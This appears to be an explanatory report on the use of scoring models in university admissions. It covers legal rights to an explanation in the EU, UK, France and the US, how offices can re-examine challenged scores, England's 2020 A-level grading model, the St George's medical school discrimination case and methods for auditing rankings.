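How much explanation an applicant can insist on depends on where the university is. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented.

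Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked. It has to use clear and plain language, especially when writing to a child, and many university applicants are 17.

The rules on automated decisions may apply to a university even if a person decides every case. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU found that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a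 contract with someone. The agency couldn't avoid the rules just because a bank made the final decision.

Applying SCHUFA to admissions takes some inference, because the case concerned credit, and a place at a public university may not be a contract. The reasoning would apply well to an office that buys scores from a vendor and rejects everyone in the bottom decile after a glance at the file. It would apply poorly to a university like the one in the field experiment, where reviewers treated the score as a rough signal and it hardly affected their decisions. A university that has never measured how much its scores affect decisions therefore can't be sure whether the reasoning applies to it, even if people make the final decision.

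Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, applicants in the EU have a right under Article 15 to a copy of their personal data. This probably includes their decile, since the CJEU has said that a customer could use the right of access to obtain a credit profile that a company had generated about her. The right doesn't necessarily entitle applicants to an explanation of the decile.

### What counts as an explanation

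The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a credit profile. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it sent also made her credit look very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

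The Viennese court handling the dispute asked an expert what CK needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data would get the same value. GRADE's bands for undergraduate grades are intervals of this kind. The company would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check the answer.

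The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges also held that a complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. They found that the law's word for "meaningful" stressed usefulness or relevance in some languages and importance in others, and decided that these senses complemented each other. According to the CJEU press release, the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

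A generic letter would plainly fail that test. An attribution list that didn't state the comparison group would probably fail too, since the applicant in the example couldn't tell whether her grades had helped or hurt. A language model's written rationale, however clear and plausible, would probably not satisfy the words "actually applied" either, because it may not reflect what produced the mark.

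The judges were more favourable to counterfactual explanations, and said the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. They suggested this for credit profiling and did not require it of every explanation. It also suits credit better than admissions. A phone company can accept every customer who passes its check, so "with a higher income you would have passed" means that CK would have had her contract. For a course with 100 places, staff can safely say only how different data would have changed the applicant's score, because admission also depends on the other applicants.

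Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding an explanation than many vendors may think. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should get. Austria had a law that normally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. A university in the EU would be unwise to sign a contract that leaves it unable to get information an applicant might be entitled to.

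These rules may change. According to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when the firm wrote.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that may matter more in admissions, because it doesn't depend on software making the decision alone. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. Annex III lists the areas covered, including education. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

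The applicant can then ask the university, as the organisation using the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, or roughly, how the process works and why the office refused them. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the university to explain why the software gave a 4 instead of a 6. The reviewer with only a decile could help explain the main elements of the decision, but somebody else would have to explain the score's role across the whole process. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

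It is hard to say when the right to an explanation begins. The AI Omnibus, which the EU passed in July 2026, delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes education among the affected areas, and the new date for them is 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation may not start on that date.

The text of the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), points to an earlier date. It delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under *Article 113*, provisions without a date of their own apply from 2 August 2026. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Omnibus did not change this general date. On a plain reading, then, applicants have had this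 right since August 2026.

A university could object that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The delayed part of Chapter III includes Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, so no system would have that classification before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already exists and that the admissions software is on it.

The other objection rests on Article 111(2), which deals with high-risk systems already in use before the delayed rules start. The Act will apply to the organisations using them only if the systems' design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Taken literally, this exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. A public university that counts as a public authority, installs scoring software in 2026 and never changes it significantly might therefore have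 until 2030 to comply.

Neither point is settled. But an office that can't say what role its score plays has a problem whatever the date, and preparing the answer takes far less work than arguing about it.

### Parcoursup in France

France has run most applications to higher education through a national website, Parcoursup, since 2018. Applicants list the courses they want, and a committee for each course examines its applicants by its own criteria, which is one reason critics have called the system opaque. Some universities have to consider more than 100,000 applications. The committees may use software, known in France as local algorithms, to produce a first ranking.

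The French Education Code lets an applicant ask for the criteria and methods that a course used to examine their application, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. The student union UNEF challenged the restrictions on access to the local algorithms before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution. In its decision of 3 April 2020 (no. 2020-834 QPC), the Council accepted that the law could protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, on the condition that each institution publishes the criteria it used and states how far it relied on algorithms once the national admissions procedure is over. The Council also noted that a committee can't base its decision on an algorithm alone.

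A refused applicant in France therefore has a good way to find out how the process worked and what educational reasons the committee gave, but may still not learn why a local algorithm ranked them 400th instead of 300th. A committee could truthfully publish "grades in mathematics" as a criterion and give "insufficient level in mathematics" as a reason without revealing how heavily its spreadsheet weighted that subject.

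### FERPA in the United States

American students can see their education records under a federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). These records can include an admissions file, which is how some UNC students discovered their computer-generated essay scores. But FERPA's definition of a student excludes anyone who has never attended the institution, so the law gives a rejected applicant no right to see the file.

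The people who can look up their scores are therefore the ones who got in. If the software regularly scored a certain kind of essay unfairly low, many of the harmed applicants would never see their scores, and the enrolled students who saw theirs would have little reason to complain. An office shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its scores are sound.

FERPA also gives applicants access to a record, which may not explain much. The Daily Tar Heel reported that the file Aidan Hunt saw at UNC contained his essay score, his SAT score and grade average, ratings in four categories, and a reader's comments in shorthand such as "ppl" for people. He could see the number the software had given him, but not how the software had calculated it. But FERPA is only a minimum, and an American university can choose to give refused applicants an explanation.

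### Whether explanations help applicants game the score

One objection to this openness is that applicants will write for the software. UNC's guidelines listed length and vocabulary among the things its essay score reflected. In the invented model above, which rewarded length, 300 words of padding would add 0.6 of a point. If half the applicants knew this and padded their essays, the other half would fall behind even though their writing was no worse, and the score would become a poorer guide to everyone's writing.

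Individual explanations can also add up to more than the office intended to reveal. Suppose two applicants compare notes. One had 7 for grades, 6 for the essay and a score of 6.6. The other had 9, 5 and 7.4. If a and b are the unknown weights:

7a + 6b = 6.6

9a + 5b = 7.4

The only solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which is the whole model. Counterfactuals also reveal information about the model. An applicant who learns that she needed either 0.5 more for grades or 0.75 more for her essay can work out that grades count one and a half times as much as the essay. Working out a real model would take many more cases, but a large admissions consultancy might have enough clients to try.

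The objection is strongest when applicants can easily change a feature without becoming better applicants. Someone who learns that grades make up 60 percent of the score can do little except get better grades, which the university presumably wants. Padding works only because the model uses length as a poor substitute for good writing. Keeping the use of length secret leaves that fault in the model and gives an advantage to applicants whose advisers have guessed that length counts. Removing the feature is a better remedy, but it won't always be possible, since applicants can game almost any measure of writing to some extent.

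Offices can also explain a decision without revealing the score's weights. They can tell an applicant what the score predicts, which of her data it used, what part it played in the decision and what a reviewer thought of her file, none of which lets her reconstruct the formula. The CJEU does not require them to disclose the full algorithm. Publishing the criteria after the admissions round has finished, as French institutions do, keeps that year's applicants from adjusting their files, although next year's applicants can still read the criteria.

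UNC's experience suggests that secrecy offers limited protection. The university did not disclose how its essay tool worked, but AI writing tools still made the ratings less useful, because even applicants who had never heard of the score could use these tools to produce clean grammar and a wide vocabulary.

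## Handling a challenge to a score or decision

An applicant who learns why an admissions office refused her may conclude that it made a mistake. Her challenge has five steps: she finds out that the office used a score, she says what she thinks went wrong, the office retrieves its record of her application, someone re-examines the file, and the office offers a remedy if she is right. A gap in what people know about the score can stop the challenge at any step.

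### Four grounds for a challenge

Challenges fall into four main types, which call for different evidence.

| Ground | Example | What the person handling it needs | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The software read a mark of 91 as 19 | The original documents and the inputs as the model received them | Correct the input, rerun the score and review the file again |
| Wrong use of the score | A reviewer treated a yield prediction as a measure of merit | What that version of the model predicted, what the office approved it for and how staff used it | Review the file again without the score, and look for others with the same problem |
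| Unsound model | The model undervalues good essays by one group of applicants | The model version and its results for many applicants | Repair or withdraw the model and revisit everyone it affected |
| Disagreement with the judgment | The reader gave her essay a 6 and she thinks it deserved an 8 | The file | A second reading, if the office allows one |

A reviewer who has the file and a decile, but not the inputs or the model version, can resolve only a disagreement about judgment. They can reread the essay and decide that it deserves an 8. But they can't find a misread mark in data they have never seen, and they can't tell whether a colleague misused the score without knowing what that version of the model predicted. One file also can't show that a model is unsound, because even a good model's predictions are wrong for some people.

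This reviewer may treat every complaint as a disagreement about judgment, because that is the only kind they can answer. They might reread the essays, still favour refusal, and write that the office has looked at the application again. That would be true, but if the complaint was about a misread mark, nobody would have investigated it.

### From the complaint to the record

An applicant who doesn't know that an office uses scores won't challenge one. Staff may not know much about the scores either. A part-time reviewer who answers the phone might tell a caller that people make all the decisions, unaware that a score determined which files got a full reading.

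Stating a ground for the challenge is harder. The applicant knows her own marks but not what the model received, so she can't say that the data were wrong. She will probably write instead that she deserved a place. The office will class this as a disagreement with its judgment, which is the ground least likely to succeed because universities often refuse to hear such appeals. An office can avoid this by showing applicants, on request, the data the model received about them, and by letting staff change the ground of a complaint once they have seen the record.

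Along with the score, the record has to include the value of every feature, the version of the model, the cut-offs between deciles and the date of the calculation. It also has to show who saw the score and whether anyone overrode it. If the vendor has replaced the model and kept no copy, nobody can recalculate the original score. Without the cut-offs, staff cannot work out which decile a corrected score would have fallen in.

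### How to re-examine a file

Someone should first compare the inputs with the original documents, line by line. This may take only a few minutes, and it will settle many complaints about data.

Staff should next run the uncorrected inputs through the same version of the model, which should produce the original score. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the model has changed, and a rerun with corrected data won't show how the error affected the score. Equally accurate models can put the same applicant in different deciles, so an office that used a newer model for the rerun could easily mistake the effect of the new model for the effect of the correction. If a language model produced the score, staff should run it several times. They can then correct the data and run the model again.

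A new reviewer should read the corrected file without seeing either score or the first reviewer's recommendation, since these could sway them. It would also help to mix the file with five others from the same round, some successful and some not, without saying which one is under challenge. A reviewer who knows about the complaint may be unusually generous or want to protect a colleague. The other files also show the reviewer what standard the office applied that year.

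After recording a recommendation, the reviewer can look at the scores and inputs and write down their reasons. They should state whether the office made an error, whether the error changed the score or could have changed the decision, and which parts of the file support the new recommendation. The office should give the applicant these reasons rather than a general statement such as "We have carefully reconsidered your application."

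The full procedure may take too much staff time. At half an hour per file, six files take three hours, so 50 challenges would take 150 hours. An office could reserve the procedure for cases where it finds an error or where the score played a substantial role. It could also use fewer comparison files, though the reviewer would then have a weaker sense of the standard.

### A 91 that became a 19

Suppose an applicant has ten marks that average 82 out of 100, including 91 in chemistry. The transcript software reads the 91 as 19. Her average falls to 74.8, which the office's system converts to 7.48 out of 10 instead of 8.2. Her essay gets a 7. With the simple model used earlier, her score should have been:

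0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.72

Instead it was:

0.6 × 7.48 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.29

If scores from 7.60 to 7.80 fall in decile 8 and scores from 7.15 to 7.30 fall in decile 5, the error has lowered her by three deciles. The office reads files in deciles 7 to 10 in full and gives the rest a quick check. A reviewer glances at her file, agrees that it looks average and recommends refusal.

| Who | What they had | Could they have noticed? |
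|---|---|---|
| The transcript software | A 19 beside nine marks averaging 81 | Yes, if somebody had programmed it to flag marks so far out of line |
| The clerk who confirmed the transcript | The document and the extracted marks | Yes, by comparing them line by line |
| The vendor that runs the scoring model | An average of 7.48 and an essay mark of 7 | No, because both are ordinary values |
| The reviewer | The document, the converted average and decile 5 | Yes, but only by working out the average again |
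| The applicant | Her own marks | Almost at once, if the office had shown her the inputs |

The reviewer had everything needed to find the error but little reason to look for it. Someone who knew that the score consisted of grades and an essay mark might have wondered how such a strong transcript ended up in decile 5, but anyone else could reasonably assume that the software had taken other factors into account.

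In the re-examination, the original inputs again give a score of 7.29, and the corrected inputs give 7.72, which puts her in decile 8. The office should use the original cut-offs to assign her new decile. If it ranked the whole pool again, her move would push one person down a decile at each of three boundaries, although nothing about those people had changed.

The new decile shows that she should have had a full reading, but doesn't prove that she should have been admitted. If the fresh reviewer recommends admission and the course still has room, the office should offer her a place. If the course is full, the office could create an extra place or guarantee her one for the following year. It should also check other transcripts with the same layout, because the software may have misread those too.

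### England's 2020 A-level grades

A misread mark is fairly easy to correct once somebody finds it, but it is much harder for one person to challenge a model that worked as its designers intended, as students in England discovered in 2020. The government cancelled A levels, the exams that many English university applicants take at 18, because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical model to produce grades instead. The model did not make admission decisions, but universities had made offers that depended on those grades, so a student with a lower grade could lose a place.

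Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students. The model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades, except where a school had few students in a subject. It predicted how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned those grades in rank order.

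The prediction for each grade k came from this formula:

Pₖ = cₖ + r(qₖ − pₖ)

Pₖ is the predicted share of this year's students with grade k or better, and cₖ is the share in past years. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. The terms qₖ and pₖ are the estimated shares of current and past students who would reach grade k, based on national data and each group's results in exams at 16. Ofqual couldn't trace everyone's earlier results, so r reduces the adjustment. It is the proportion of students with traceable results in the current or past group, whichever is lower.

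In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 percent of a school's past students had achieved a B or better. The national estimates were 38.3 percent for those students and 43.7 percent for the current ones, and r was 0.89:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent

The school had 35 students, and the model gave 47.5 percent of them a B or better, which is 16.6 students, rounded to 17. The student ranked 17th got a B and the student ranked 18th got a C, whatever grades their teachers had submitted. The model gave 96.9 percent a passing grade, which rounds to 34 students, so the student ranked last failed. These grades were provisional, because the exam boards could still move students near a boundary to keep national results in line.

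Final A-level results were lower than the teachers' grades in 39.1 percent of 718,276 cases, or about 281,000. They were one grade lower in 35.6 percent of all cases, two grades lower in 3.3 percent, and three or more lower in 0.2 percent. About 2 percent of results were higher than the teachers' grades.

Ofqual had good reason to adjust the teachers' grades. Accepting them would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have given their students an advantage. In tests on 2019 results, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. But the tests assumed that the rank orders were correct, and an error of one grade could still leave a student below the grade their offer required.

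According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the model also gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, because no model could reliably predict results for so few. This was sensible, but it favoured small classes. About 70 percent of the schools that entered students for German had small groups, and the share of German students with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction. In psychology, where only 8 percent of schools had small groups, the difference was half a percentage point.

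### Why students could hardly appeal against the model

Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020) allowed schools to appeal on a student's behalf if an exam board had not followed its procedures, used the wrong data or made an administrative error in issuing the result. Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* confirms that students could not appeal to an exam board themselves. Guidance for students on the website of Caroline Ansell, then a member of parliament, explained that a school couldn't appeal just because it disagreed with the model.

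Students couldn't appeal against their teachers' judgment either. According to Ofqual's *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS/A level and Project qualifications*, a student who suspected bias or carelessness at school had to make a malpractice complaint instead. Of the four grounds in the table above, wrong data was therefore the main one a student could use, and only if the school agreed to act.

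Whittaker (2020), in *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A-levels*, reported a partial exception that let schools appeal if their past results were not a "reliable basis" for predicting those of 2020. A school whose whole year group was unusually strong might have had a case, but one brilliant student in an ordinary year group at a school with poor past results would have found it much harder to appeal. The school's data were right and the exam board had followed the rules, so there was no error to report. The exam board OCR reportedly warned the government that the model was producing rogue results of this kind, and Ofqual reportedly replied that appeals would correct them.

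Students got their grades on 13 August. The government had promised the day before that they could appeal using mock exam results, but Ofqual published the conditions on 15 August and suspended them within hours. Two days later, after protests and the first steps towards legal action, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model's grades before any court had ruled on them. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students in the end received their teacher's grade or the model's grade, whichever was higher.

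The reversal helped everyone whose grade the model had lowered, and none of them had to prove an individual error. But it came after some popular courses had filled, and about 15,000 students who had missed their first-choice offers now met them. Durham University offered students incentives to wait a year. A university that withdraws an unsound admissions model would face the same difficulty, because it would owe many applicants new decisions after filling most of its places.

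Data errors remained even without the model. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* records 2,060 appeals over GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, claiming that a school had submitted incorrect data. This was the most common ground for GCSE appeals that summer.

### What the law counts as human involvement

An applicant who challenges an automated decision may have a legal right to human intervention. The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies, so it covers universities in the EU. Article 22(3) applies when software alone makes a significant decision because a contract requires it or the applicant has consented. The university must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

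The article doesn't spell out what the human has to do. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. A reviewer with only a decile could hardly do that. But the right helps least when somebody has already looked at the file, because the university can argue that software didn't decide alone. (The SCHUFA ruling weakens that argument if the person relied heavily on the score.)

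In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026 and apply to universities. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which would include an admissions decile. The Act permits more kinds of automated decision than the GDPR does, but organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

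The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review in more detail. It covers scores and rankings that materially influence decisions about education enrollment, even if a person makes the final decision. After a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its important limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors behind it. These requirements overlap heavily with the seven questions reviewers should be able to answer about any score.

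The rights are weaker than this definition suggests. The office has to provide human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Applicants can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the law doesn't require the office to correct scores, predictions or opinions. The applicant in the invented case could therefore insist that the office change 19 to 91, but she would have to rely on the human review to challenge her decile 5 score. She couldn't sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

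It is also unclear how much the law will help rejected applicants. It applies to a "person doing business in Colorado" and doesn't specify whether that includes a public university. A university subject to FERPA can meet its duties under the Colorado law through its existing procedures for student records, if they offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. But those procedures may leave out rejected applicants, because FERPA doesn't cover them. The attorney general's rules could settle this.

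Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this depends on the attorney general finishing the rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the law.

California's privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 that cover automated decisions about education enrollment. Businesses that make such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who doesn't know what a decile predicts would fail the first requirement. The underlying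 privacy law mainly covers for-profit businesses, so the rules could apply to a large for-profit college but not to the University of California or private nonprofit universities such as Stanford.

Virginia Tech's essay check would probably count as human involvement under most of these definitions, whether or not any of them applies to the university. But someone who helps mark four short answers hasn't reviewed the decision to refuse an applicant, and may have no power to change it. If that applicant challenged the refusal, the university would need a different person to review it, with access to the whole file and the authority to admit her.

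### When courts defer to academic judgment

Judges are reluctant to decide who deserves a mark or a place. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld the university's decision to dismiss a student from a medical programme without letting him retake an exam he had failed. It held that courts should override such a decision only if it departs so far from academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". English courts take a similar view of marks and degree classes. In England and Wales, the independent complaints scheme for students also excludes matters of academic judgment, and it generally doesn't cover rejected applicants.

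This deference has limits. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the English Court of Appeal let a student pursue a claim that her university had broken its own rules, even though it would not have reconsidered her marks. Deference also does not protect unlawful discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to defer to Harvard and UNC over their use of race in admissions.

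A court could therefore refuse to decide whether an essay deserved a 6 or an 8 and still find that an office had acted unfairly by misreading a 91 as a 19 and declining to check, because copying a mark correctly takes no academic judgment. An applicant would also have a better chance arguing that the office used a score for a purpose its own policy ruled out than arguing that they were good enough to be admitted.

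It is less clear whether a score is an academic judgment. A university could argue that its faculty chose and tested the model, much as they might design a marking scheme, and that courts should respect the result. That argument is reasonable if the faculty understood what they were choosing, but much weaker if the office bought the score from a vendor and nobody on staff can explain what it predicts. Under the test in *Ewing*, an applicant could then ask who had exercised professional judgment about her application. A fresh reviewer's written reasons would give the office a good answer, but a record containing only a decile and the word "agree" would not.

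## Checking whether the ranking is sound

An admissions office needs results for many applicants to show that a model ranks people badly, though re-examining one file can show that software misread a mark. An audit checks those results against stated criteria to find out whether the ranking measures what it should and treats groups fairly. The office should write down the criteria before anyone sees the results, because there are many ways to measure accuracy and fairness, and one of them will usually make the model look good.

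The order of the steps matters. Measuring a model's accuracy is pointless if it predicts something the office doesn't care about, and comparing groups means little if the data are wrong for one of them.

| Step | Records needed | Who usually holds them | What a reviewer may notice that a data team would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the ranking is for | Office policy, contract, training notes for readers | Admissions director | Colleagues use the ranking for something else |
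| Test whether the target stands for that purpose | Definition of the target, and the rules that earlier committees or markers followed | Vendor or data team; director for old policies | The committee had a rule in those years that it has since dropped |
| Check the data | Original documents, features as the model received them, training files | Admissions office and vendor | A grade is ordinary at one school and exceptional at another |
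| Measure accuracy and calibration | Scores, decisions, later grades | Data team and registrar | Several badly scored files have something in common that no feature records |
| Compare groups | Scores and outcomes by group, for all applicants | Data team, often with restricted access | A group that has no box on the form is doing badly |
| Test stability under retraining | Training files and code | Vendor or data team | Two applicants who keep changing places don't differ in any way that matters |
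| Examine how reviewers used the scores | Log of scores shown, recommendations, times and overrides | Admissions office or the supplier of its software | Why colleagues overrode the score or stopped looking at it |

A reviewer can supply most of what is in the last column without understanding the model at all.

### Why agreement with past decisions is not enough

An office that uses a ranking to decide which files to read first needs different evidence from one that uses it to predict who will do well. Lee and colleagues argued that predicting admission suited a tool for directing attention within the same office's process, and that later grades would reflect only one of the university's goals. This reasonably supports using the ranking to set a reading order, but gives no reason to think that the applicants at the top will be better students.

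A ranking is valid for a purpose if good evidence shows that it serves that purpose. Agreement is only how closely the ranking matches somebody's decisions or marks. A model that agrees closely with past decisions copies the office well, including the office's mistakes. A university can check whether a student passed the first year, but only for students who enrolled. Rolston, the physicist who criticised GRADE, therefore slightly overstated the problem when he told Inside Higher Ed that he can check whether software has correctly picked out pictures of dogs, but that with decisions about people "there's no obvious correct answer".

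### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s, a London medical school, St George's, mistook its screening program's agreement with human assessors for evidence of fairness. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted to save time and make selection more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications, then wrote a program to mimic them. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants before the interview stage.

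The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act, investigated. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, discusses its findings. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. About 70 percent of the applicants the school interviewed received offers, so if those 60 had done equally well, they would have received about 42 offers a year.

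No one could have detected this from the agreement rate. Sixty applicants are 3 percent of 2,000, so a program could wrongly turn away that many people and still agree with a perfectly fair panel 97 percent of the time. At St George's, as the BMJ editorial stressed, the program was reflecting a bias that the selectors already had. A higher agreement rate there would have meant that the program was reproducing their discrimination more closely.

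Staff had several chances to stop the program. IEEE Spectrum reports that some reviewed it because they were concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They noticed that it used names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and had only a marginal effect. The Commission's report also records that the program's operator had told a superior, who took no action. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission.

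St George's gave a different account in Times Higher Education's *Figure it out*, saying it had no idea that the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the school reviewed it. Both accounts might be true of different people. The Commission criticised many staff for not knowing what was in the program, and those who did know for not reporting the bias.

A school can admit more minority students than its neighbours and still reject many unfairly, if more apply. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so comparing the two schools would have reassured anyone checking for unfairness. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who had applied.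 *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) made this kind of comparison for 6,901 people who had applied to British medical schools in 1990.

The Commission also advised that everyone involved in computer-aided selection should find out what the program contains, and that nobody should be solely responsible for any stage. Franglen had written the program, assessed applicants himself and reassured the colleagues who questioned it. According to Hansard's *St George's Medical School*, the record of a parliamentary answer, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. It tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three of them.

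Software can also leave clearer evidence of discrimination than human selectors do. In this case, the program gave the Commission concrete evidence in the form of a written rule that took off 15 points. Other medical schools may well have discriminated as much or more, but their selectors left no such rule. Modern models seldom contain a rule that anyone can read, so an auditor would have to score the same files under different names.

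### Essay traits that researchers could check

Researchers can validate a score more convincingly if it measures something that other people can look for in the file. CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?* describes models that detect seven personal traits in application essays, including intrinsic motivation and "prosocial purpose" (a willingness to help others). The University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Pennsylvania led the work, which drew on more than 300,000 anonymous applications from 2008 and 2009. Each included a 150-word essay about activities or jobs. Admissions officers and trained undergraduates marked samples of the essays for the traits, and the team trained language models on their marks.

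The team then checked the models in three ways. On new essays, the models' ratings largely matched those of human readers. The models found the traits about equally often across demographic groups, except that women were slightly more likely to show prosocial purpose, as earlier research had found. Finally, applicants whose essays showed leadership were more likely to graduate from college within six years, even after the researchers accounted for test scores, demographics and other factors.

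The third check is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the opinions of the people who marked the essays. But the relationship was small, so it is of little use for judging any one applicant. Stephen Hutt, one of the researchers, suggested using such models to find students who need support in their first year, where a mistaken prediction would do less harm than in selection.

Finding a trait equally often in two groups doesn't prove that the model is equally accurate for both. Suppose 30 of 100 essays in each group show leadership, and the model picks 30 from each. It could be right about all 30 in one group and only 15 in the other. To find out, an auditor would need enough human-marked essays from each group.

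The models also don't measure whether an essay is true. The sentence "I donated clothing to a homeless shelter" gets a 99.8 percent probability of prosocial purpose, and anyone can write it. Since applicants can now ask a chatbot for sentences like that, an office would have to repeat all three checks on recent essays. No college was using the models when the university described them. Sidney D'Mello, another of the researchers, said the models should never replace experienced admissions officers.

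### Checking that the data still mean the same thing

To look for misread documents, an auditor can draw a random sample of files and compare each feature with the original document. Even if a sample of 200 files contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent (with 95 percent confidence), or 300 people in a pool of 20,000. Extra files from unusual schools and countries are worth adding, because the software is more likely to misread them.

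Even a correct entry can mean different things in different years. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same university as the field experiment. In 2019–20, when the university still required test scores, 92 percent of applicants submitted them. After it made scores optional, an average of 67 percent did. A blank therefore probably meant a late score in the first year, but in later years it often meant that the applicant had chosen not to send one. A model trained on both periods could treat both kinds of blank the same way. A data team might notice only that there were more blanks, but any reviewer who worked there during the policy change would know why.

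### Accuracy, calibration and missing outcomes

As with GRADE, the percentage of correct predictions is a poor test of the ranking when an office refuses most applicants. Looking at which applicants rank highest is more informative.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained a model on 44,293 applications from three earlier rounds and used it to rank the 15,540 from 2022–23. They treated the top 20 percent as the pool the office would read first. The office had admitted or waitlisted 47 percent of that pool, compared with 21 percent of all applicants. Sorting by level of mathematics and then by test scores would have produced a pool in which only 37 percent were admitted or waitlisted.

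The model was clearly better than the simple rule. But the same figures imply that about 55 percent of the people the office admitted or waitlisted were outside the top pool (those inside it made up 0.47 × 20 = 9.4 percent of all applicants, out of the 21.1 percent admitted or waitlisted). If the office had filled its class from the top pool without reading further, it would have missed most of the people it went on to admit or waitlist.

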